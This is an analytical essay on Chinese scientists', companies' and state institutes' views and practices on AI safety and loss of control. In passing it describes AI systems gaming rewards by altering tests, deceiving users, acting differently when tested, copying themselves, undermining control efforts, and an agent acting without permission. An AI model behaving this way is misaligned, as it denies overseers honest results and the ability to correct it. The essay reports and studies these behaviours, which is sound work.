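Zhang Bo thinks that people have already lost control of AI, in a limited sense. In 2022 he said that everyone had expected this to happen only when robots approached human intelligence, yet "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that Zhang was talking about the difficulty of controlling neural networks, which he considers unreliable and hard to explain. This is a much smaller problem than being unable to shut a system down. But he has also said that if machines become more intelligent than people, people will lose control of them, so such machines need restriction and regulation.

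Zhang's technical remedy is what he calls third-generation AI. The first generation followed hand-written rules and was rigid. The second learns from data, and is more capable but less robust and harder to explain. The third would combine knowledge with data to get the strengths of both. He also wants rigorous evaluation, supervision of AI from research to use, and legal penalties for deliberate misuse. Yet he doubts that control can ever be complete. If people want intelligent machines, he says, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and must allow them some freedom and initiative. Third-generation AI doesn't obviously answer the difficult question of how much freedom is safe.

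Both Zeng and Zhang link the danger to consciousness. Zeng describes superintelligence as a life-like entity with "autonomous consciousness", and Zhang warns of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Zhang probably means something closer to long-term goals and the ability to plan. An AI system could pursue the wrong goal without feeling anything, so the danger would remain even if machines can never be conscious.

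Huang Tiejun has thought about the subject longer and more enthusiastically than most. In 2015 he wrote that there was no fundamental obstacle to building a machine "superbrain", and that such machines could run continuously, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted it was unclear whether people would meet "angels or devils".

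Huang also co-wrote the 2021 paper on AGI with Gao Wen and five others. They trace the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a "consciousness" that people can't control. Their remedies are muddled, because they suggest evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values but then say that this would be extremely difficult and that only emulating a whole human brain would work.

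By mid-2025 Huang's remedy was to develop defences faster. He said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. The analogy suits hackers and fraudsters better than loss of control, because a spear doesn't decide whom to attack and developers increasingly use AI to build the defences too. Huang may be calm partly because he expected human-level AI to take a long time. In 2024 he still put it about 20 years away.

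Xue Lan argues for better coordination between governments. On the panel with Sanders, he said the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. MIRI lists him with Yao and Zeng among those worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the remark it quotes is only about the agreements. The joint statements he has signed are better evidence of that worry.

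### Why others see less urgency

The sceptics mostly argue about timing and priorities. The most prominent, Gao Wen, called AGI a distant possibility in 2024 and put development first in 2026. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a report that people could lose control of AGI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon (summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

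The think tank ranked the danger by when it might arrive, but Zeng's remark at the UN suggests that how long the remedy would take also matters. If it takes decades to give a superintelligence reasons to protect people, a danger 20 years away is already urgent. People who agree about when AGI will arrive could therefore still disagree about what to do now.

Another doubt is about who defines the danger. An essay from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues that countries now compete to define AI risk. The effects of nuclear weapons can be measured, but nobody can conclusively show whether mass unemployment or a superintelligent takeover is the greatest risk from AI, so countries are free to emphasise the risks that suit them. The essay gives the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" as an example. That may well be true,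 but a warning can serve a country's interests and still be correct, and Yao and Zeng have no obvious reason to promote an American agenda.

### The 45-degree law

The best-known Chinese idea in AI safety is the AI-45° Law, Zhou Bowen's answer to the conflict between speed and safety. He presented it at WAIC in July 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024), a position paper he co-wrote, then proposed it as a guiding principle for reaching trustworthy AGI. Zhou may have borrowed his graph of the idea from METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, which had published a similar one shortly before his speech.

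The "law" is a recommendation: Zhou wants an AI system's safety to increase by the same amount as its capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, the system would follow a 45-degree line from the origin, along which the two are equal.

A system below the line is more capable than it is safe. Zhou's team puts today's AI there and calls the imbalance "crippled AI" in slides for the conference paper *Position* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A system above the line is safer than its capability requires. AI should not stay there for long either, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), because that would hinder development and industrial use. Short-term movements in both directions are acceptable. Zhou also proposed yellow lines as warnings and red lines that AI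 must not cross.

The slope is hard to measure because nobody has agreed on a unit for safety or capability. If *c* is a system's capability score and *s* is its safety score, then under the law, Δ*s*/Δ*c* should equal 1 over the long run. But changing the safety test from a 100-point scale to a 200-point scale would double the slope to 2 without any change in the system. A slope of 1 is only meaningful if a point of safety is comparable to a point of capability.

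Sun and colleagues use benchmark scores between 0 and 1 on both axes, which gives the axes the same range but not the same unit. A model that scored 0.7 on capability and 0.6 on safety would fall below the line. If testers replaced a random half of the safety questions with easy ones that every model passes, its safety score would rise to about 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8, moving it above the line. Choosing harder questions could push a safe model below the line.

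A system can also have a slope of one without being on the line. If safety starts 0.3 behind capability and both rise at the same rate, safety stays 0.3 behind.

Concordia AI's website scores 47 leading models separately on capability and safety. Labenz describes a graph there on which proprietary models, mostly American, are on or slightly above the 45-degree line, while open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tend to be below it. The ranking is useful, and it matches what the American testing group FAR.AI found about how easily users can get round models' safeguards. But whether a particular model is above or below the line depends on how Concordia AI built the scores. A single safety score can also hide different trends. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

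Even with agreed units, it isn't clear why safety and capability should rise at the same rate. If Zeng is right that capability amplifies small errors, safety might have to rise much faster. Safety work may also need to remain ahead of capability for years, which the warning against staying above the line would discourage. Labenz took the law to imply that there is little point in making safeguards robust against capabilities that don't exist yet. That is sensible for ordinary products, where developers can fix a fault after it appears, but much less so if the first serious failure is irreversible.

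A better version would drop the slope and say which safeguards each level of capability requires. Zhou moved in this direction at WAIC in 2025, when he proposed five levels of AGI, each with its own safety standard. A level-four system, which outperforms 99% of human experts in many fields, should have what he calls "evolutionary" reflection to keep it safe. The wording is vague, but a requirement of this form avoids the problem of units. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory's risk assessment, also avoids it by sorting risks in seven areas into green, yellow and red zones.

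### Making AI safe and making safe AI

Zhou also distinguishes "making AI safe", which means building a model and then reducing its dangers, from "making safe AI", which means designing a system to be safe from the start. *R²AI* (2025), a paper from Zhou's team, puts most current practice in the first category, including RLHF, guardrails and red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Zhou made the same argument to regulators and companies in 2026 in the official magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports his complaint that companies build models first and add guardrails later.

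Sun and colleagues admit that both approaches have weaknesses. Fixes after the fact are brittle and only react to known threats, while built-in safety struggles with dangers the designers didn't foresee. Their solution resembles mathematical induction. Developers would first build a system they can verify to be safe, then update it only through steps that preserve safety, so every later version would be safe too. Throughout, an attacker would constantly look for weaknesses, and a verifier would turn the attacker's findings into improvements.

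The logic is sound, but the conditions are very hard to meet. Nobody has a mathematically checkable definition of "safe" for a general-purpose language model, so even the first step is not yet possible. Induction also requires every step to hold. If each update had an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault that the verifier missed, the chance of getting through 100 updates without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

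The laboratory's main attempt to put the law into practice is *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a model trained through reinforcement learning with automated checkers that reward safe and correct reasoning. Its developers report that safety and general ability improved together, which is evidence that the two don't always conflict. But they applied this training to an existing base model, so by the standard in *R²AI* it looks more like "making AI safe" than "making safe AI". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* likewise finds no obvious fundamental difference from how other leading developers train their models, so for now "making safe AI" is more of a research goal than a method.

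### The joint statements

The main joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings. Yao founded the series in 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, and two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), participants at the Venice meeting called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments and researchers to work together on the risks.

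The fourth meeting, in July 2025, produced the Shanghai Consensus. The signatories included Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, several researchers from Zhou's laboratory, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were among the foreign signatories. The Shanghai Consensus warns that future AI systems may deceive people and escape control, and that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

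The signatories made three requests:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should provide assurance that it is safe.
- The world should agree on red lines for how AI systems may behave, in a form that allows others to verify compliance.
- Funders should invest in AI that is safe by design.

Concordia AI writes in its account of the meeting that earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, and it sees the new wording as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since its chief executive took part in the meeting and signed the statement.

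The London statement of April 2026 puts more weight on misuse than on loss of control. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item on preventing widespread harm from AI-driven attacks, gives the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories expected people with few resources to gain, within a year, some of the hacking abilities that only states had before. They put biological attacks next and mentioned loss of control near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

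Yao and his colleagues may have changed their emphasis without becoming less worried about control. AI's hacking abilities had grown quickly, and China and the United States may find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than against a hypothetical superintelligence.

The London demands would also burden developers more. The signatories wanted governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, backed by a legal agreement rather than voluntary promises alone. They considered delays particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Many Chinese models have open weights, so Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were supporting a restriction that could hurt Chinese companies. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of real concern than another call for cooperation would be.

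The statement ends, "Preparing before capabilities emerge, rather than after, must now be the default posture." This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety shouldn't stay ahead of capability for long.

### What the growth in research shows

Chinese researchers are publishing more work on AI safety, which suggests that the scientists' concern is more than talk. Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models. Labenz reports that it lists a couple of papers a month for 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. He puts the monthly figure for English-speaking countries between 50 and a few hundred.

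Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month over the six months to May 2024, and identified 11 research groups that had written a large share of them. So monthly output seems to have jumped from a couple of papers to about 15 within roughly a year, and then grown almost fourfold in the next two years. The later growth is more informative, because the first jump followed ChatGPT and started from very few papers. But the later growth might partly reflect growth in AI research as a whole, so a better measure would be safety papers as a share of all Chinese papers on advanced AI.

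To qualify for the database, a paper must be Chinese and must concern frontier safety. Both conditions require judgement about, for example, how to treat a paper with authors in both Beijing and California, and which topics count. The 2024 report's examples of frontier topics include making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". A reader commenting under *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* used a broader definition, searching CSET's map of scientific research for groups of AI safety papers with a substantial Chinese share. The reader found eight, mostly about tricking or explaining machine-learning systems, which are older topics and less closely tied to loss of control.

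The paper counts don't measure quality, since a minor new benchmark adds as much to the total as a major advance. They also don't show whether any company uses the results, or why researchers wrote the papers. A method that makes a model refuse to help build a weapon can also make it refuse to discuss politics, so companies and regulators have reasons to fund such work even if they don't fear losing control of AI.

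The papers' topics are more revealing than their total number. Chinese teams have studied whether AI systems can copy themselves, whether they behave differently when they recognise a test, and whether they deceive users. These subjects have little to do with censorship. Labenz found that many of the papers closely resembled earlier Western ones, probably both because Chinese researchers share the same concerns and because they are following a fashionable field.

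New institutions are somewhat better evidence, because they commit people for years. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI. Its founders want to send students abroad and host foreign researchers, and its founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing. Speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models, and said they wanted to join the best of about 16 such hubs worldwide. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the launch, so the organisers don't seem to have staged it mainly for a foreign audience.

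The hub is part of a university, which is typical in China. In the United States, small nonprofits funded by a few wealthy donors did much of the early work on AI safety. China has no comparable sector, so most of its safety researchers are academics with conventional careers. This probably gives the field more standing with officials but makes it harder to spend a decade on an unpopular idea.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written before the hub opened, called Chinese efforts on catastrophic risks from frontier AI "zygotic", meaning they had barely begun.

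### How representative are these scientists?

The same few people appear at meeting after meeting. Zhang Ya-Qin, Gao Wen, Zhou and Zeng took part in a safety forum that Concordia AI hosted at WAIC in July 2024. Zeng chaired a meeting on frontier risks in March 2026, with Xue among the advisers, according to its organiser, the Chinese-led World Internet Conference (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

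International meetings attract people who already worry about AI, are senior enough to be invited and feel free to speak. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped found the dialogues, so their presence doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. English-language sources make the bias worse, because much of what foreigners read comes from organisations such as Concordia AI and MIRI. These organisations look for statements about safety, so they have nothing to translate from Chinese professors who never think about loss of control.

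Most of the honoured experts in Zeng's 2021 survey saw an existential risk in strong AI. This suggests that concern extends beyond the scientists who usually speak about it, though the sample was small and not random. At WAIC, by contrast, safety was an established topic, but its share of the programme barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when the conference had over 100 smaller forums in total.

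Statements from newcomers, as Zheng was in 2025, are probably more informative than another speech from Zeng or Yao. At the same conference Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. In 2026 a team under Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a report on the ethics of superintelligence, which its co-publisher, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, announced in *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026). These are only three cases, and Yu was talking about misuse rather than loss of control.

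Even if the worried scientists are a minority, they have unusual access to the state. Zhou chairs an AI safety group at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. His deputies include people from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from Yu's academy, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee's priorities for the year include agent safety, along with more routine work such as protecting personal information.

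## What do Chinese AI companies say and do about safety?

Zhou's group writes its standards for companies such as Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The leaders of these companies say much less than the scientists do about losing control of AI, so their decisions about models are often better evidence of what they think than their speeches are.

### What company leaders say

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is from the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI. It collects statements by company leaders and evidence of what their companies do. It grades nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Three are Chinese: Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek.

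Zhipu's leaders are the most outspoken of the three. In October 2025 Zhang Peng, the chief executive, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed too, but none of those companies' leaders did. Zhang and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, have also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems.

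Yet Zhipu also aims to build a "fully self-training" model. Taken literally, this is close to what Zheng Nanning warned about at WAIC in 2025. If a model chose its own data, tasks and rewards, people would have fewer chances to notice a mistake. The phrase may mean something more modest, such as training on problems that software can grade without human help, which developers already do. Zhang can consistently want self-training and oppose superintelligence only if he knows where self-training would stop, and Zhipu has published no such limit.

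Tencent's chief scientist has described self-improvement as a plain idea. In one sense it is, because developers everywhere use today's models to write code and produce training data for the next ones. There may never be a single moment when AI starts to improve itself, but a gradual process can still escape oversight if each generation of models does more of the work and people check less of it.

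Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Wu was also selling cloud computing, which such a project would need in enormous quantities. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba's leaders rarely speak publicly about extreme risks.

DeepSeek says little publicly about safety or anything else. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. Apart from the leaked remarks to investors, Liang Wenfeng has been almost silent. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference in late 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He worried that AI would eventually do all of people's work, which is a different fear from people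 losing control of AI.

The index leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance. Decisions Moonshot and ByteDance made in 2026 are better evidence about those two companies than the index would have been.

### AGI without superintelligence?

Visitors to Chinese companies often come away thinking that the companies take AGI seriously but seldom discuss superintelligence. The visitors are roughly right about AGI, though the companies define it modestly. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Chinese developers define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. DeepSeek, for example, is moving into images and other media because it thinks AGI will require them. This account comes from conversations with unnamed people at a conference, so it can't show how widely developers share the definition.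 If they do share it, it would be natural for them to worry about jobs, as Chen does.

Zhang and Tang discuss superintelligence as a danger, while Wu treats it as a goal. Company researchers also publish on how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisor. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes a January 2025 paper from DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, in which two strong models debate a question and a weaker model learns from the debate how to supervise a strong one. In March 2025, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu proposed that when an AI's answers are too hard for people to judge, people instead judge critiques of those answers, or critiques of the critiques. The people in their experiments found this easier, but current AI models struggled to do the same with their own work.

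Companies rarely seem to discuss superintelligence as a danger that might change their own plans. Even Zhang's signature supports a general ban and doesn't indicate what Zhipu would do without one.

### Promises and whether companies kept them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. Three Chinese firms signed, including Zhipu. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. In 2026 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it still had no official framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with a framework, more than double the number at the start of that year.

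More Chinese companies signed China's own safety commitments. On 24 December 2024, 17 firms endorsed a set that the AI Industry Alliance drafted. The alliance is close to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government think tank that Yu Xiaohui heads. The signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. They promised to fund safety teams, attack their own models to find faults, protect their data and infrastructure, allow more outside oversight, and research the safety of advanced AI, especially agents.

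Concordia AI called these commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. It also noted that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on risk thresholds. A threshold is a test result, set in advance, that would make a company add safeguards or stop. Without one, a company can employ a safety team, run every test and release a model regardless of the results.

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and it pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. But it wanted the answers to compile best practices, so a company could cooperate fully without telling the public anything.

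In July 2025 companies repeated the commitments under CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on the risks of the most advanced AI. DeepSeek was absent. It may have objected to the additions, but they were small. Beijing controls its dealings with the media, so it may have needed permission to appear, or it may have seen no point in signing almost the same text twice. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about its safety work. Its lack of a published framework is slightly stronger evidence, and Zhipu and Alibaba haven't published one either.

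| | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Chief executive signed the 2025 superintelligence statement | Yes | No | No |
| Answered the Future of Life Institute's survey | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety framework, June 2026 | No | No | No |
| Overall score in the index (maximum 4.3) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

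Zhipu has signed more than Alibaba and answered more questions, but their scores are almost identical. The method even favours Zhipu slightly, because two of the 37 indicators track whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence. A panel of seven experts, including Zeng Yi, set the grades. All three Chinese companies got an F for existential safety.

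The index mostly measures disclosure. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them. Low grades are also not limited to Chinese companies. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall, and no company in the index scored above a C+.

Zhipu's survey answers give a rare view inside a Chinese developer. Its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product problems such as stopping users from tricking the model into breaking its rules. Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping AGI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing fast and many solutions were uncertain. It also said it had a written policy to notify a regulator if testing showed a model exceeded Zhipu's "unacceptable-risk" threshold.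 Zhipu hasn't published the threshold, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the policy offers.

### Who tests the models

All three Chinese companies in the index got an F for risk assessment because they disclosed too little about their testing for dangerous capabilities. But Alibaba got credit for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for how it handled an incident in which an agent acted without permission. Its engineers evidently report unwelcome results even though its leaders are silent about extreme risks.

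State-backed institutes have done some of the safety work that the companies have not. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with the thresholds that the companies' commitments lack. Models in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and those in the red zone require the developer to suspend development or deployment. The laboratory tested recent models from China and abroad and put none of them in the red zone. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI institute, and its methods and choice of risks had moved closer to British and American practice.

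The framework binds only those who adopt it. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also trains its own models, which gives it the skill to test other developers' models but may create a conflict of interest.

CAICT tests company models too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports results from July 2025 for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. The other two were presumably in a higher category. But CAICT anonymised most of its results, so customers can't use them to choose a safer model, and a bad result doesn't embarrass the company.

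State testing of Chinese companies' models is expanding to cover severe risks, even if the companies themselves publish few such tests. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its main safety benchmark, which had focused on content, attacks on models and applications. Concordia AI called this the benchmark's most comprehensive update yet. Concordia AI also reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

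### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the best public comparison of Chinese and foreign models over time. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report covered models from 15 developers up to the third quarter of 2025, and *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the results.

In each area, Concordia AI bases a model's capability and safety scores on existing benchmarks. For hacking, the capability tests include questions about cyberattacks and exercises in which the model must break into a system. The safety tests include StrongReject, which tests a model's safeguards against 31 ways of getting around them. Concordia AI also publishes a risk index for each area.

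The monitor also identifies the riskiest models without adding the two scores together, using what Concordia AI calls the "risk Pareto frontier". This is the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 60 for capability and 50 for safety, model B scores 70 and 40, and model C scores 80 and 60. A is not on the frontier, because B is more capable and less safe. B and C are both on it, because C is more capable than B but also safer, so neither is clearly riskier. In the 2025 report, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

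In the year up to that report, the highest risk index reached by any model to date rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This measure can't fall, and one high-risk model can raise it even if every other model becomes safer.

The results for individual Chinese companies were more varied:

- DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen models and MiniMax became riskier early in the year and then improved, for hacking, biological and chemical risks.
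- Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology.
- Only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting attempts to get round their safeguards.

The improvement at three Chinese developers is some evidence that they respond to safety problems, though the summary doesn't show what caused it. They may have reacted to bad publicity or regulators, or changed their training for unrelated reasons.

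Loss of control is the hardest area to measure. Concordia AI partly relies on MASK to assess it, a test of whether a model's statements match its beliefs. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50. Honesty is relevant because a model that lies about its actions is harder to correct. But a model could be honest throughout the test and still resist being shut down, or it could behave well because it recognised that it was being tested.

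These scores are old for this field. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July 2026, and in August its *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. They rose much less in 2025. Some of the new rise might come from changes to the platform, so the two sets of figures are comparable only if Concordia AI recalculated the old ones.

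### Four decisions in 2026

Moonshot is the clearest case of a Chinese company giving up some capability for safety. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

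The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points on its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced. Much of its hacking skill probably comes from being good at programming in general, which no company would want to remove.

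Removing material from training suits a company that publishes its weights, as Moonshot did with this model in November. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Teaching it what it never learned takes more work, although determined attackers could supply the missing material themselves. Moonshot's choice is better evidence of concern than a signature, because it lowered the model's score on a test that customers can see.

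Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, as Concordia AI noted in September. In a staged release, a developer gives some users access before others so that it can find problems while it can still fix or withdraw the model. For a company that releases open weights, publishing them is the most important stage. In their London statement, Yao and his colleagues wanted to be able to delay that stage. How much the stages help depends on whether a bad result in one would have stopped the next, and Zhipu has not published a framework that would settle this.

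DeepSeek has worked on preventing agents from gaming their rewards. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which software checks the agent's work and rewards success. An agent that should repair a program might learn to earn the reward by altering the tests so that the broken program passes. This is a small-scale alignment failure, since the agent pursues what the developer measured instead of what they wanted.

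DeepSeek would have reason to fix this even if it never thought about catastrophe, because customers don't want to pay for an agent that fakes its results. The work may still help with more dangerous systems, but training against cheating could also teach an agent to hide its cheating. Zhipu seems aware of this risk. In its survey answers, it endorsed caution about training away undesirable reasoning, since the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

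ByteDance's new department is probably the least informative of the four commitments, though it sounds like the biggest. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says that the department ranks equally with Seed, which develops the company's models, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. It reportedly grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. Its work includes finding and cleaning data, generating artificial data and checking quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. This suggests that the department handles training data and perhaps acceptable content. Its seniority could still become useful if ByteDance let it delay a model.

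### Why company frameworks are thin

A lack of worry about loss of control probably explains much of why some Chinese AI companies haven't published safety frameworks. Graylin and colleagues report that loss of control is largely absent from Chinese developers' priorities, and that developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. But Zhipu hasn't published a framework either, even though its chief executive and chief scientist have both acknowledged existential risks. Something other than a lack of worry is stopping the company, or at least nothing is pushing it to publish.

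Several people at WAIC blamed a shortage of computing power, arguing that American export controls leave Chinese developers with fewer chips for testing and that a developer short of resources will cut corners. This is plausible for tests that use a lot of computing power, especially tests of agents that must run for hours. It is a weak explanation for having no framework, because writing down which results would stop a release takes hardly any computing power. xAI has plenty of chips and Mistral can buy them freely, yet both failed the index. Chinese companies also want the export controls lifted, so they would have reason to make this argument even if it were false.

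Commercial pressure is a better explanation, though it accounts more easily for a framework with loopholes than for having no framework. A company that promises to stop at a threshold may lose customers to one that promises nothing. Graylin and colleagues found that, outside video generation, Chinese developers earn little at home from people using their models and depend increasingly on foreign demand. A delay could therefore hurt them. But American companies also face fierce competition, and they still published frameworks, although they later weakened their promises to pause.

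The remaining explanation is that Chinese companies regard setting standards as the government's job. Chinese law already requires them to register algorithms, pass security assessments before release and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and the loss of a licence. Even draft rules and nominally voluntary standards influence companies, because they show what regulators will want next. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this system may partly explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary promises. US companies, by contrast, made such promises when there were few laws on AI.

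This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for why worried and unworried companies look so similar on paper, and why Zhipu would report a dangerous model to a regulator but not tell the public what its threshold is. Deferring to the government is also convenient. Developers told Graylin that they found existing rules burdensome, so they are unlikely to volunteer for more.

The institute found no Chinese law, technical standard or draft regulation that applied to existential safety, only speeches and general guidance about keeping AI under human control. A company can therefore obey every rule without having a plan for an agent that resists correction. Some of the institute's reviewers called leaving the matter to the government "complete passivity".

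New standards would test this explanation. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan that included future standards on loss of control, risk assessment and agent safety. Two months later, a committee under the industry ministry proposed finishing related standards within two to three years. If companies adopt thresholds soon after a standard requires them, deference was probably the main obstacle. If they comply with the wording but release models as before, indifference or competition would explain their behavior better.

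## What do Chinese researchers say in private?

Surveys and company documents reveal little about what the engineers who train China's AI models think. But in 2026, several foreigners visited Chinese laboratories and conferences and wrote about what they heard. Two of them met young engineers who had given little thought to AI's effects on society. Another wrote a WIRED article headlined *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*. In July, a transcript leaked that seems to show how Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek talks to investors in private.

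The fullest accounts are by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States; Kevin Xu, who writes a technology newsletter; Will Knight, a reporter at WIRED; and Nathan Labenz, the podcast host.

| Visitor | When in 2026 | Places and people | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | Late April to early May | Researchers at Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai, Ant Group and Tsinghua | Many conversations off the record |
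| Xu | Nine days in four cities, on the same trip | Researchers at eleven labs, including DeepSeek, ByteDance and MiniMax | No remark linked to a particular lab, with a few light exceptions |
| Knight | June, and later in the summer | A conference in Beijing, several labs and companies, and Fudan University in Shanghai | None stated |
| Labenz | Two weeks in July | WAIC in Shanghai and a launch event at Tsinghua; researchers, company leaders and ordinary residents | Chatham House Rule |

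Under the Chatham House Rule, people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Labenz did not name the people he met or their institutions, except when discussing published work and public speeches.

### One spring tour, several reports

Lambert described the spring trip in *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects, and Xu described it in a separate newsletter, Interconnected. They travelled with other American and British writers and researchers, and Xu estimates that he met people from about 85% of China's leading labs. White, who was also on the trip, recalls in *Eight Days in China* that some conversations were public and many were discreet. Lambert's and Xu's reports largely agree, but their agreement is only weak confirmation because the two men attended many of the same meetings and Xu read Lambert's report before writing his own.

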